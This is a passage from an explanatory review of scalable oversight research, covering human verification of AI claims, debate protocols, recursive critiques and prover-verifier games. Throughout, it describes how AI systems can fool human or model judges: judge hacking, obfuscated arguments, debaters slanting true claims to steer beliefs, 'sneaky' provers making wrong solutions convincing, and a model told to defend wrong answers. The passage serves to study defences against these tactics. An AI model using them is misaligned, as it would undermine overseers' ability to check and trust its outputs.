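| 0.9 | 35% | 81% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 90% | 95% |

When abilities cluster in this way, a person with narrow knowledge can check far more than p^m suggests, and an explanation that makes a whole field accessible helps more than explanations scattered across fields.

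In the worst case, every output has at least one feature that people can't judge. Suppose a reviewer can judge nine of a program's ten features but can never tell whether it contains a hidden back door. Then p is 0.9, but the reviewer can check none of the programs instead of 35% of them. Explaining that one feature would make them all checkable. A developer therefore learns little from the share of features people can judge, and should look at which features they can't judge in which outputs.

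### Checks that exceed the budget

Sometimes a person can judge each claim in an explanation, but there are too many to check them all. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse this problem for a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes. In their example, a conference organizer checks a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and repeatedly picks one at random to check against the records.

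If there are 100 requirements and the schedule violates one of them, each check has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. Zhang and colleagues let the organizer accept the schedule only after enough successful checks to keep the risk of accepting a faulty one below a chosen level. For a risk of 5%, this takes 299 successful checks, so it would be quicker to check all 100 requirements once.

Human error makes this worse. Suppose the organizer gets each check right 99% of the time. They need 302 successful checks, and a single failure leads them to reject the schedule, so they might accept a valid schedule only if they make no mistakes in all 302, which has a probability of about 5%. Checking each requirement once is better, but over 100 checks the organizer still has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, which could lead them to reject a valid schedule. In practice, they would recheck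 any requirement that seemed to fail, which would take a little more time.

A check that reveals more can solve this problem. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). A person can check the result without redoing the multiplication by using a test devised by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, which multiplies the matrices by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so its chance of passing five tests is at most about 3%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five random checks can meet their standards for accepting true claims and rejecting false ones when direct multiplication with the same effort cannot.

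Their calculation assumes values for the mental load of each check. In their model, a person's reliability depends on this load and on the person's expertise and effort. More checks leave less effort for each one, and fatigue limits how many the person can do. They have not measured these quantities in people, and their simulations used only language models. It is therefore unknown how often a person could manage all the checks that a real explanation requires.

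### A first round that adds nothing

People can build on what they have learned from earlier explanations. Suppose a person can judge a set of features, C₀, at the start. The first round of teaching adds the features the AI can explain in terms of C₀, which gives C₁. The second adds those it can explain in terms of C₁, and so on. If the first round adds nothing, C₁ is the same as C₀, so the AI has only the same explanations to offer in the second round, which adds nothing either.

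A more capable AI may not help here, because the person needs an explanation close enough to what they already know. A reviewer who has never learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock) will learn nothing from an account of encryption that assumes it, but might follow that account after a lesson about clocks. Schut and colleagues chose leading grandmasters partly because they hoped AlphaZero's ideas would fall within the grandmasters' zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not alone.

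The same difficulty affects schemes in which people train assistants to help them check harder outputs. In Leike and colleagues' recursive scheme, for example, people need to judge some outputs reliably before they can train the first assistant. If each output depends on ten independent features and people can judge a fifth of all features, even a million outputs will probably include none that they can use.

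They can start with simpler tasks. If each output depends on only two features, they can check 4% of outputs, or 40,000 in a million. They can train an assistant on these, but they cannot be sure its explanations will remain sound when outputs depend on ten features. They could also fall back on weak-to-strong generalization and hope the model learns more than their judgments contain.

### What mistaken ratings can still reveal

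When no explanation can help a person recognize a feature, a developer may still be able to learn what the person wants from their mistaken ratings. Lang and Forré examine when this is possible. In their model, a rating is a weighted sum of the feature strengths the person believes they saw, and each weight expresses how much the person likes or dislikes that feature. A developer who knows both the believed and the actual strengths can try to work out the weights.

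Lang and Forré give an example of a reviewer who rates four programs on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program is valid but contains a vulnerability that the reviewer misses. Because the reviewer believes that none of the programs contains a vulnerability, the weight they give to vulnerabilities does not affect any rating. The ratings are the same whether the reviewer dislikes or likes vulnerabilities, so a developer who tries to infer the reviewer's values from the ratings could end up rewarding vulnerable code.

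A fifth program can remove this ambiguity if it is also valid and contains a vulnerability that the reviewer notices. Suppose the reviewer gives it a value of −9 and the misjudged program a value of 1. The reviewer believes the two differ only in the vulnerability, so the vulnerability's weight must be −10. A developer who knows that the misjudged program is also vulnerable can then correct its value from 1 to −9, even though the reviewer never discovers the mistake.

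More generally, the ratings determine the value of every output if each output's actual feature strengths can be obtained by adding and subtracting multiples of the strengths the person believed they saw in the rated outputs. If the developer knows nothing about the weights in advance, this condition is also necessary. When the condition fails, the remaining ambiguity consists of all the changes to the weights that would alter some output's value without altering any rating. Prior knowledge can reduce this ambiguity. In another example, a child rates stories, and the developer knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. Three stories are then enough to determine four weights, because either of those two weights gives the other.

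All this requires the developer to know exactly which features the person uses, what the person believes about each rated output, and which features the outputs actually have. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with a condition they call *covering*. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows, possibly with different features. If a developer's model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity, the person's ratings determine the correct values even if the developer never learns the true model.

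The drawback of a covering model is that it has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and may have more. For example, a developer who replaces "vulnerability" with ten specific kinds of vulnerability has to determine ten weights and may need ratings that distinguish between them.

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal features of a large AI model. This would work if a linear formula could translate those features into the person's features in a way that also matched the person's beliefs. The AI would have to represent the person's concepts, but the person would not have to understand the AI's reasons, as an explanation requires. The method might therefore help when explanations rely on concepts the person does not know. But it is so far only theoretical. It also cannot reveal how much a person cares about a feature they never recognise in any output, unless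 the developer already knows something about the person's values.

### Are the most valuable abilities unexplainable?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, gives a more general reason to expect explanation to fail where it matters most. Cheng argues by contradiction. Suppose people could fully explain a language model, meaning that they could write readable rules describing its behaviour on every input. These rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied if-then rules collected from human experts. But expert systems have proved much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such rules exist, and that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules cannot capture.

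The history of expert systems shows only that the ones people built were weaker than language models. A set of rules that reproduced everything a language model does would be as capable as the model, but nobody has built such an expert system. The conclusion is also too strong, because even if readable rules cannot capture everything a model does, what they do capture may still be valuable.

Cheng argues that the obstacle is one of principle, because skill depends on many variables that continuously affect one another. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the force he applies and the gap between the bones. Cheng holds that no list of separate rules could describe this skill. But a language model runs on a digital computer, so its parameters and arithmetic already form a finite list of separate rules.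 People cannot understand the list because it has billions of entries.

The more modest claim that a full explanation could be too long for a person with limited time to follow is easier to defend. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model it explains must be wrong about some inputs.

Checking an output, however, does not require a full explanation of the model. The conference organizer can compare a speaker's two sessions without knowing how the model produced the schedule. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency". Cheng's rules would have to describe the model's behaviour on all inputs, whereas a verifiable explanation need only establish one feature of one output. Cheng also accepts that partial explanations of a model's internals are useful for science and safety, and recommends restricting what a model can do instead of trusting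 it. Checking outputs fits this advice because a sound check does not depend on the model's honesty.

The reply does not help a developer predict how a model will act on new inputs, which still requires a faithful explanation of the model itself. Some individual outputs may also have no explanation short enough to check. In one position that Schut and colleagues describe, most players would capture with a rook and continue their attack on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. A strong player can follow any one continuation and agree that it favours AlphaZero. To confirm that the queen move is best, however, they would have to rule out every alternative move, taking into account every response the opponent could make, and nobody has found a short argument that does this.

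## Breaking an explanation into small checkable claims

Nobody has found a short argument for AlphaZero's queen move, but a person can check many long arguments if the AI breaks them into claims small enough to judge one at a time. The result is a tree of claims called a *decomposed explanation*.

### The explanation as a tree

The claim the person wants to confirm is at the top of the tree. The claims below it support it, and they may rest on further claims. The person can directly judge the claims at the bottom, called *leaves*. Each point in the tree, or *node*, contains a claim and the AI's answer about whether it is true. Every node above the leaves also needs a rule for using the claims below it to decide whether its own claim is true.

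Suppose an AI reports that a charity spent a grant only on the purposes it had promised. The report depends on two claims: that the AI's list of 199 payments is complete, and that every payment served a promised purpose. The first depends on one smaller claim, that the listed amounts add up to the total that left the grant account. The second depends on 199 smaller claims, one for each payment, which can be checked against its invoice.

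At a leaf, the verifier compares a claim with the evidence, such as a payment with its invoice. At a joining step, the verifier assumes the lower claims are true and checks whether the higher claim follows. If the charity had moved part of the grant to a second account and spent it from there, the report could be false even though all 200 leaves were true. The mistake would be in inferring from the total that the list was complete.

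The verifier works up from the bottom of this tree, confirming a claim only after confirming every claim below it and the step that joins them. Other trees may use a different rule, such as requiring only a majority of the lower claims to be confirmed.

People may judge a step of an argument badly when they can't see the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and others in 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Software can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, but most fields have nothing comparable.

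### How small errors add up

Suppose a person checks all 200 leaves of the charity report and wrongly objects to 1% of true claims. If these errors are independent, the chance that the person objects to something in an entirely correct report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To bring this below 5%, they could wrongly object to only about one in 3,900 true claims.

Checking every flagged claim a second time would help. It adds about two checks per correct report, and only 2% of correct reports would then contain a claim the person rejects twice. But if the person catches a false claim 90% of the time, requiring two rejections lowers that rate to 81%. The second check must also be independent of the first, but someone who misunderstands a certain kind of invoice will probably misread it both times.

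The person may not have time to check everything. If one of the 200 claims is false and they check 20 at random, they have a 10% chance of picking the false one and a 90% chance of recognising it if they do, so they find it 9% of the time. If an honest opponent has found the false claim and points to it, the person catches it 90% of the time with a single check. They don't have to trust the opponent, because they check the claim themselves. Debate and critique both use a second model to direct the person's attention in this way.

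A dishonest opponent can exploit the person's mistakes in the same way. Suppose the 1% of true claims that the person wrongly rejects are predictable, for instance because the person always misreads invoices in a foreign currency. About 87% of correct reports then contain at least one such claim, and an opponent who knows the person's habits can point to it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term *judge hacking* for AI systems that learn to exploit people's beliefs, intuitions and biases. A later section covers debate experiments with human judges.

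### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. One model, here called the *proposer*, defends an answer, and a second model, the *critic*, attacks it. In the recursive form, the proposer splits the answer into smaller claims and the critic picks one to dispute. The proposer then splits that claim, and so on until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The model that is right about this last claim wins.

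If each claim splits into ten and the debate goes down three levels, the tree has 1,000 leaves, but the person judges only one of them. Irving and his co-authors proved that, in an idealised setting, a judge who can do only fairly short calculations could decide any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

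Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the proof requires the critic to work out which of the proposer's claims is false, and that this may take far more computation than making the claims. Irving and his co-authors assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, for whom the difference doesn't matter.

### When no one can locate the flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the consequence for real debaters, called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A proposer makes a false argument, and the critic cannot find the flaw, even if the critic knows that it exists.

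Suppose the proposer claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. The proposer splits the possible divisors into 100 ranges and claims that no range contains an actual divisor. The critic runs a standard test and learns that the number is not prime. But the test does not reveal a divisor, and finding one for a number of this size can be beyond any existing computer. So the critic knows that at least one of the 100 claims is false but can only guess which.

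The person cannot simply accept the critic's claim that the argument has a flaw, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument. They also cannot take the critic's failure to find a flaw as a sign that the argument is sound. Questioning the proposer may not help, because the proposer may not know where the flaw is either.

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution called *doubly-efficient debate*. The proposer writes out an entire computation, and the critic redoes the steps and points to one that is wrong. The critic can always find the flaw, and the person judges only the disputed step. However, this works only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full. Li and colleagues note that if every claim splits into q others over d levels, the work grows in proportion to q^d, although the person still answers only one question.

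The same three researchers changed the critic's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The *prover* splits the claim as before, but the *estimator* only has to say how probable each smaller claim is. The prover then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. This lets the estimator express doubt without knowing where the flaw is. For the 600-digit number, the estimator might give each range a 99% chance of containing no divisor. A prover who doesn't know where the divisor lies cannot show that any one estimate is wrong.

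A true claim can win such a debate only if the argument for it is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates would not change the conclusion. Even if the number really is prime, the estimator could answer 99% for every range, and an honest prover would struggle to show that any one of these figures should have been 100%. Without stability, the method is still sound, because an honest estimator can defeat a false claim, but it may not be complete, because an honest prover may fail to establish a true one.

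Li and colleagues identify two further limitations. First, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Second, the estimator has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, but the winning reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. Li and colleagues expect this to make training harder than if one honest strategy beat every opponent.

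### Arguments that survive a few errors

Their own protocol achieves this by forcing the proposer to use stable arguments. The proposer splits a claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. The critic may object that the conclusion depends too heavily on individual claims, and if the objection is correct, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random for the next round.

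In one example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose the proposer claims that 66 of 99 papers are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are wrong. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has a chance of at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, of picking a wrong one. If the proposer had claimed only 50 papers, a single wrong claim could reverse the conclusion, and the critic might have only a 2% chance of picking it.

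Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity from computer science called *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. The critic gives each smaller claim a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion add up to at least 1. With q claims, ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition:

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion needs all n of its supporting claims to be true, one error reverses it, so every weight must be 1 and ρ = n. A critic that picks claims with probabilities proportional to their weights has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong one. The critic only has to understand how the argument fits together and does not need to know which claims are wrong.

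A debate with d rounds therefore exposes a false answer with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)^d

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this probability is 1 in 64. Raising it to 95% requires repeating the debate 191 times, with one human judgment each time. If every claim rests on 99 others, the full tree has 970,299 leaves. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only ask the person questions and record the answers. If no argument for this answer has a ρ below 4 and no two leaves contain the same question, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgments.

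The same claim can have both a fragile and a stable argument. The list of 100 ranges is a fragile argument that a number is prime, because one divisor refutes it. The Miller–Rabin test, a calculation that starts from any chosen smaller number, provides a stable one. A prime passes for every choice, but an odd number of this size that is not prime fails for at least three quarters of them, so a critic who picks one at random has at least a 75% chance of exposing a false claim.

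But many important claims have no stable argument. The charity report is false if even one payment was improper, and claims about security often have this form too. Sometimes the proposer can make a weaker claim, such as that at most 10 of the 199 payments were improper. If this is false and the proposer vouches for all 199, at least 11 are improper, and 53 random checks have a 95% chance of finding one. An auditor might accept the weaker claim about payments, but few people would accept a program if they were assured only that at most 10 of its 199 functions leak passwords.

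The protocol also assumes that an honest proposer can find a stable argument and answer every claim in it, and that the person's answer at a leaf is always correct. Someone who wrongly rejects 1% of true claims would have an 85% chance of rejecting at least one over 191 debates, even if the proposer never made a false claim.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge's mistakes may do more harm in training than in a single debate. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theorists mostly asked whether a winning strategy exists and neglected whether debaters can learn it. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards at first and have to infer them from verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers.

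In ordinary learning from labelled examples, some methods eventually make only about one mistake for each wrong label. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can be much more sensitive to a judge's errors. In some tasks, a learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, five wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 50 mistakes. The proof shows that such tasks exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

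They also found tasks that two opposed debaters cannot learn, but that two cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating debaters raise objections to discover what the judge accepts, rather than to win. This result qualifies the usual case for debate, which relies on competition to bring out the truth. It also raises the question of what would keep cooperating debaters honest if they wanted something other than the correct answer.

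The model of Zhang and colleagues, which an earlier section used for the conference schedule, allows mistakes by both parties when a person questions a single AI. The AI may fail to supply what a check requires, and the person may carry out the check incorrectly. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that they carry it out correctly. Zhang and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that a false claim passes every check the person gets wrong. Its chance of passing a check is then at most

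p = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/p after each passed check. If any check fails, they reject the claim. To limit the probability of accepting a false claim to at most δ, they accept only when the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds whatever the AI says, even if it adapts its answers to the person's questions.

Suppose δ is 5%, so the score must reach 20, and a false claim has a 50% chance of passing a correct check. A person who does 99% of checks correctly needs five passes to accept a claim. If the AI always supplies what is needed, they accept a true claim at least 95% of the time. A person who does only 80% correctly needs six passes, and is only guaranteed to accept a true claim at least 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Allowing for human error in this way protects the person from false claims, but may make them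 reject most true ones.

A review can therefore be too short or too long. In one of the paper's numerical examples, any review of 2 to 11 checks meets both error targets. With one check, the reviewer is too likely to accept a false claim, and with 12, too likely to reject a true one.

Smaller checks are not always better either. In the matrix example from the previous section, direct multiplication has a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product, which is above the 5% limit, while the five random checks have a 3.3% risk. But if direct multiplication takes half the mental load that Zhang and colleagues assumed, its risk falls to 3.4% and it also meets both targets.

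The person's choice of questions can also undermine the guarantee, because an AI may steer the conversation towards the parts of a schedule that have no conflicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed share of the questions for random checks from the complete list of requirements. If half the questions are random and there are 100 requirements, each question still has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing a conflict, however the AI steers the conversation. The person can use the other questions to follow up anything that looks suspicious.

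The hardest number to establish is c. It has to hold even if the AI presents accurate records in a layout designed to confuse, so an average success rate from a group of volunteers is not enough. In two simulations, Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. In the second, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku accepted 12 wrong answers in the first simulation and 18 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neither simulation used the evidence score, so the results provide little evidence about whether the guarantee would hold in practice.

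### Critiques, and critiques of critiques

A critic can also show the person a flaw without a debate. Marro and colleagues built a test of AI models around the witnesses described earlier, which are short, checkable certificates of failure. They call an answer *critique-resilient* if no critic produces a valid witness against it. This criterion replaces the answer key, which people may no longer be able to write for very hard questions.

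In their test, one model writes a mathematics question and answers it. The question counts only if this answer survives critiques from every other model and nobody shows that the question is ambiguous or contradictory. A second model then answers the question, and the first may claim that the second's answer is wrong. Models that took no part vote on whether that claim is correct. If the voters disagree, people examine the specific error alleged, the witness, and the models' debate about it.

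Marro and colleagues used the results to rank eight models. The rankings were stable, agreed well with conventional tests and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges. This is evidence that the method can compare models, though a stronger critic might later find errors in answers that survived criticism.

If critiques are also too hard to judge, a person could judge critiques of the critiques instead. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each further level makes judging easier. They recruited 32 graduates and used 64 multiple-choice questions per task. At the first level, a person saw two answers to a question, with the reasoning for each, and gave their own verdict. At the second level, a person also saw two critiques from the first level.

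On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, accuracy was 66% for people who answered alone, 83% for critics and 91% for critics of critics. Accuracy rose in the same order on the other four tasks. Because each level also takes more people's work, Wen and colleagues compared critics of critics with a majority vote among critics that took the same total effort. Critics of critics were more accurate by four percentage points in mathematics, which is two or three questions. The difference was less than three points on the other tasks, and there was none on Chinese reading. Most of the improvement over people working alone thus came from the first critique and from combining several opinions.

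The study then used harder questions and had models write the answers and critiques. People working alone got 44% of the mathematics questions right. When they judged pairs of answers from a model that was right 63% of the time, they got 69% right. They reached 70% at the second level and 66% at the third. The pattern was similar with a smaller model's answers to the same questions and to questions on English reading. The drops at the third level were one to three questions out of 64, so they may be due to chance, but the results are no evidence that each further level makes judging AI outputs easier.

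With the witnesses of Marro and colleagues, a person only has to decide whether one alleged error is real. A person judging critiques of critiques still sees the original question, both answers and both critiques, and has to decide which answer is right. A critique of a critique is therefore easier to check only if the earlier critics have found the points that matter.

### Storing claims that someone has checked

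The methods described so far start again with every output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose using *knowledge objects* to store what people have checked. Each object contains a claim or procedure, the evidence for it, the conditions under which it holds, and a record of who has validated it. Their proposed system extracts these objects from work that people and AI do together, such as code reviews.

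In their example, an AI advises programmers not to share a single database connection across a busy web service. The object contains the claim that sharing causes errors above 100 requests per second, with 12 incident reports and some load tests as evidence. A senior engineer examines it and records high confidence for web services, but not for programs that process data in batches. Six weeks later, a colleague finds an exception and adds it to the stated limits, where every later user will see it.

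Liu and colleagues want to capture *implicit knowledge*, the habits and judgments that experts rarely write down but that models learn from records of their work. Because this is hard to define, they instead require each stored object to be understandable, verifiable, traceable to its sources, open to correction and reusable. Like Fok and Weld, they stress that being understandable isn't enough.

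One objection is that people cannot validate claims as fast as AI produces them. Liu and colleagues reply that only important claims need an expert's attention, and that when one engineer validates a claim, 99 others can benefit. This could save a great deal of checking. But the 99 others can confirm only that a colleague approved the claim, so they rely on that colleague having checked it carefully. A mistaken approval would spread to all of them. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal. It most needs a comparison of how many errors people make with and without validated objects.

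### What resists decomposition

Some claims can't be broken into small parts that a person can check. Marro and colleagues exclude subjective judgments, because no short excerpt can prove that an essay is dull. They also exclude claims that something exists when nobody can produce it. Zhang and colleagues add creative work, disputed judgments, questions whose evidence is unavailable, and claims about what a program does on every possible input. A claim about every possible input sometimes has a short proof, as with the counter that must reach zero, but random tests cannot replace that proof.

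Other claims split into parts, but one part is as hard to check as the whole. A doctor may confirm ten facts for an operation and five against it and still not know whether to operate. The hard part is the joining step, where the doctor weighs the facts against each other. Claims of completeness often have the same problem. Each payment on the charity's list is easy to check, but to confirm that nothing is missing, the verifier has to know where else the money could have gone.

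The person may also check the wrong claim. Zhang and colleagues warn that a formal version of a statement may not mean the same thing as the original, and that an AI may accurately report a source that is wrong. Checking a tree of claims can establish only the claim at the top, so someone has to judge whether that claim is what the person wanted to know.

### True claims that steer the judge

A debater can influence the judge's other beliefs even when every claim is true and the verdict is correct. Suppose two models debate whether a bridge needs repairs. It does, and any three of ten true pieces of evidence would prove it. A model that is biased towards one building firm could choose the three that also make a rival firm's earlier work look careless. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but may also come to distrust the rival.

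Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, mathematically analyse a debater's freedom to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They give the debater two goals, winning and revealing something about a hidden fact irrelevant to the question. The debater may pursue the second goal in any way that keeps its chance of winning high enough.

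Their proof uses the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgments. At each step, the proposer reports a probability, and the judge rules against it only if a disputed report is off by more than a fixed tolerance. The proposer can therefore report slightly higher probabilities if the hidden fact is true and slightly lower ones if it is false. Each report reveals very little about the fact, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Similarly, a dozen tosses are too few to reliably tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time, but about 6,800 are enough to do so with 95% accuracy.

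This result is about how much information the debate contains. Holland and colleagues did not test whether people notice that information or change their minds because of it. As a partial remedy, they propose that the critic compare reports across many rounds to look for a persistent slant in one direction. This limits how much the proposer can slant its reports, but it gives the judge more work, and smaller slants can still get through.

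## Training models to give explanations that can be checked

Breaking an answer into small claims helps only if a person can judge the claims, and rewarding a model for being right does not teach it to write such claims. Developers can also reward it for making its answers easy to check. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with explanations of a model's outputs, and researchers have since extended the idea to explanations of what happens inside a model.

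### When only the answer counts

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution. Later in training, much of the text became unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

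The researchers gave contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong in solutions the model wrote before this training. They were slower and less accurate with later solutions, especially on problems the model often got wrong. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors.

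### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions *legible*, meaning clear and easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and others proposed in 2021. A *prover* writes solutions, and a *verifier* estimates whether each one is correct. The verifier is a much smaller model that stands in for a person. In the main experiment, its initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The prover is a single model that plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect ones that do.

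The game uses problems with known answers, half for training the prover and half for training the verifier. In each round, the researchers train a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. They then train a fresh copy of the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning. Tricks that worked in one round become training examples for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

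OpenAI illustrates this with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

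The prover's reward has to combine two aims, being convincing and being correct or incorrect as the role requires. For each problem, the prover writes several solutions. Let V′ be the verifier's score for one of them minus the average score for all of them. The reward is

V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role

−V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not fit the role

−1 if V′ ≤ 0

An unconvincing solution earns a penalty even if it fits the role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving a fixed penalty to every solution that did not fit the role, however convincing it was. The sneaky prover then quickly learned to write wrong solutions but was slow to make them convincing, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell their solutions apart without learning to check the mathematics.

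The theory behind the game uses strict versions of completeness and soundness. Completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept every one of its solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. In an idealised game, the verifier commits to a strategy first, and the prover can respond with any strategy. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the stable outcomes of this game are exactly those that meet both conditions. This guarantee doesn't extend to training real networks, so they measured how hard the verifier was to fool.

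They did this by training new provers that played only the sneaky role. These provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of them fooled a verifier from any round after the first within the 8,000 training steps allowed.

Training worked poorly when the verifier was either far smaller than the prover or the same size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they may also have chosen poor settings for these sizes.

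### What the game did for people

Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as the original model's, although the prover solved substantially more problems. The training used only the small verifier's scores and the known answers, so solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check.

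In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, the sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge. The game retrains the small verifier on each new kind of flaw but doesn't prepare people for it. If the result holds, a developer who uses the game also ends up with a model that can deceive people when told to, because both provers are the same model.

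In another pilot with similar flaws, the prover had no roles and earned its reward only by convincing the verifier, much as in RLHF. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly.

The game requires known answers to decide which solutions to reward, so developers cannot use it to train models on the problems where people most need help. They would have to train on problems with known answers and hope that the model's solutions to other problems are also legible. Kirchner and colleagues used one set of fairly easy problems and did not test whether legibility carries over in this way.

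### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the game produced half the improvement that rewarding correctness alone did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

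One possible cause is that the prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text, whereas a person can work through false starts on a hard problem before writing a clean proof. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested training one model to find answers and a second to turn the first model's working into a legible solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a *solver* only to be correct and then leave it unchanged. A *translator* receives the solver's working and rewrites it for a small verifier. As in the original game, the translator has a sneaky role, in which it defends a wrong answer. Let s be the solver's solution, τ(s) the translation and v the verifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The system should meet three conditions on every problem:

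faithfulness: τ(s) has the same final answer as s

completeness: if τ(s) is correct, v(τ(s)) = 1

soundness: if any solution z is wrong, v(z) = 0

Completeness no longer requires every answer to be correct, as it did in the original game. If the solver makes a mistake, a faithful translator repeats the wrong answer and a sound verifier rejects it. Kim and Lee proved that the stable outcomes of their idealised game are exactly those that meet all three conditions.

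Kim and Lee tested the method on 1,024 school problems, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion as verifier. The solver was right on 57.0% of the problems and the translations on 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game was right on only 22.3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the new method's advantage, since the prover in the original game had no separate working to build on. They note that this lack of preliminary reasoning could be another main cause of the tax.

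It is also unsurprising that the translations kept the solver's accuracy, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it. The study did not test with people whether the translations are easier to check. In one example, the problem is to find the total number of books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds, the faithful translation gives 42 books for the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translation contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The faithful translation is short and tidy, but it leaves out the addition, 42 + 126 = 168, that would show which answer is right.

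### Legible and faithful explanations

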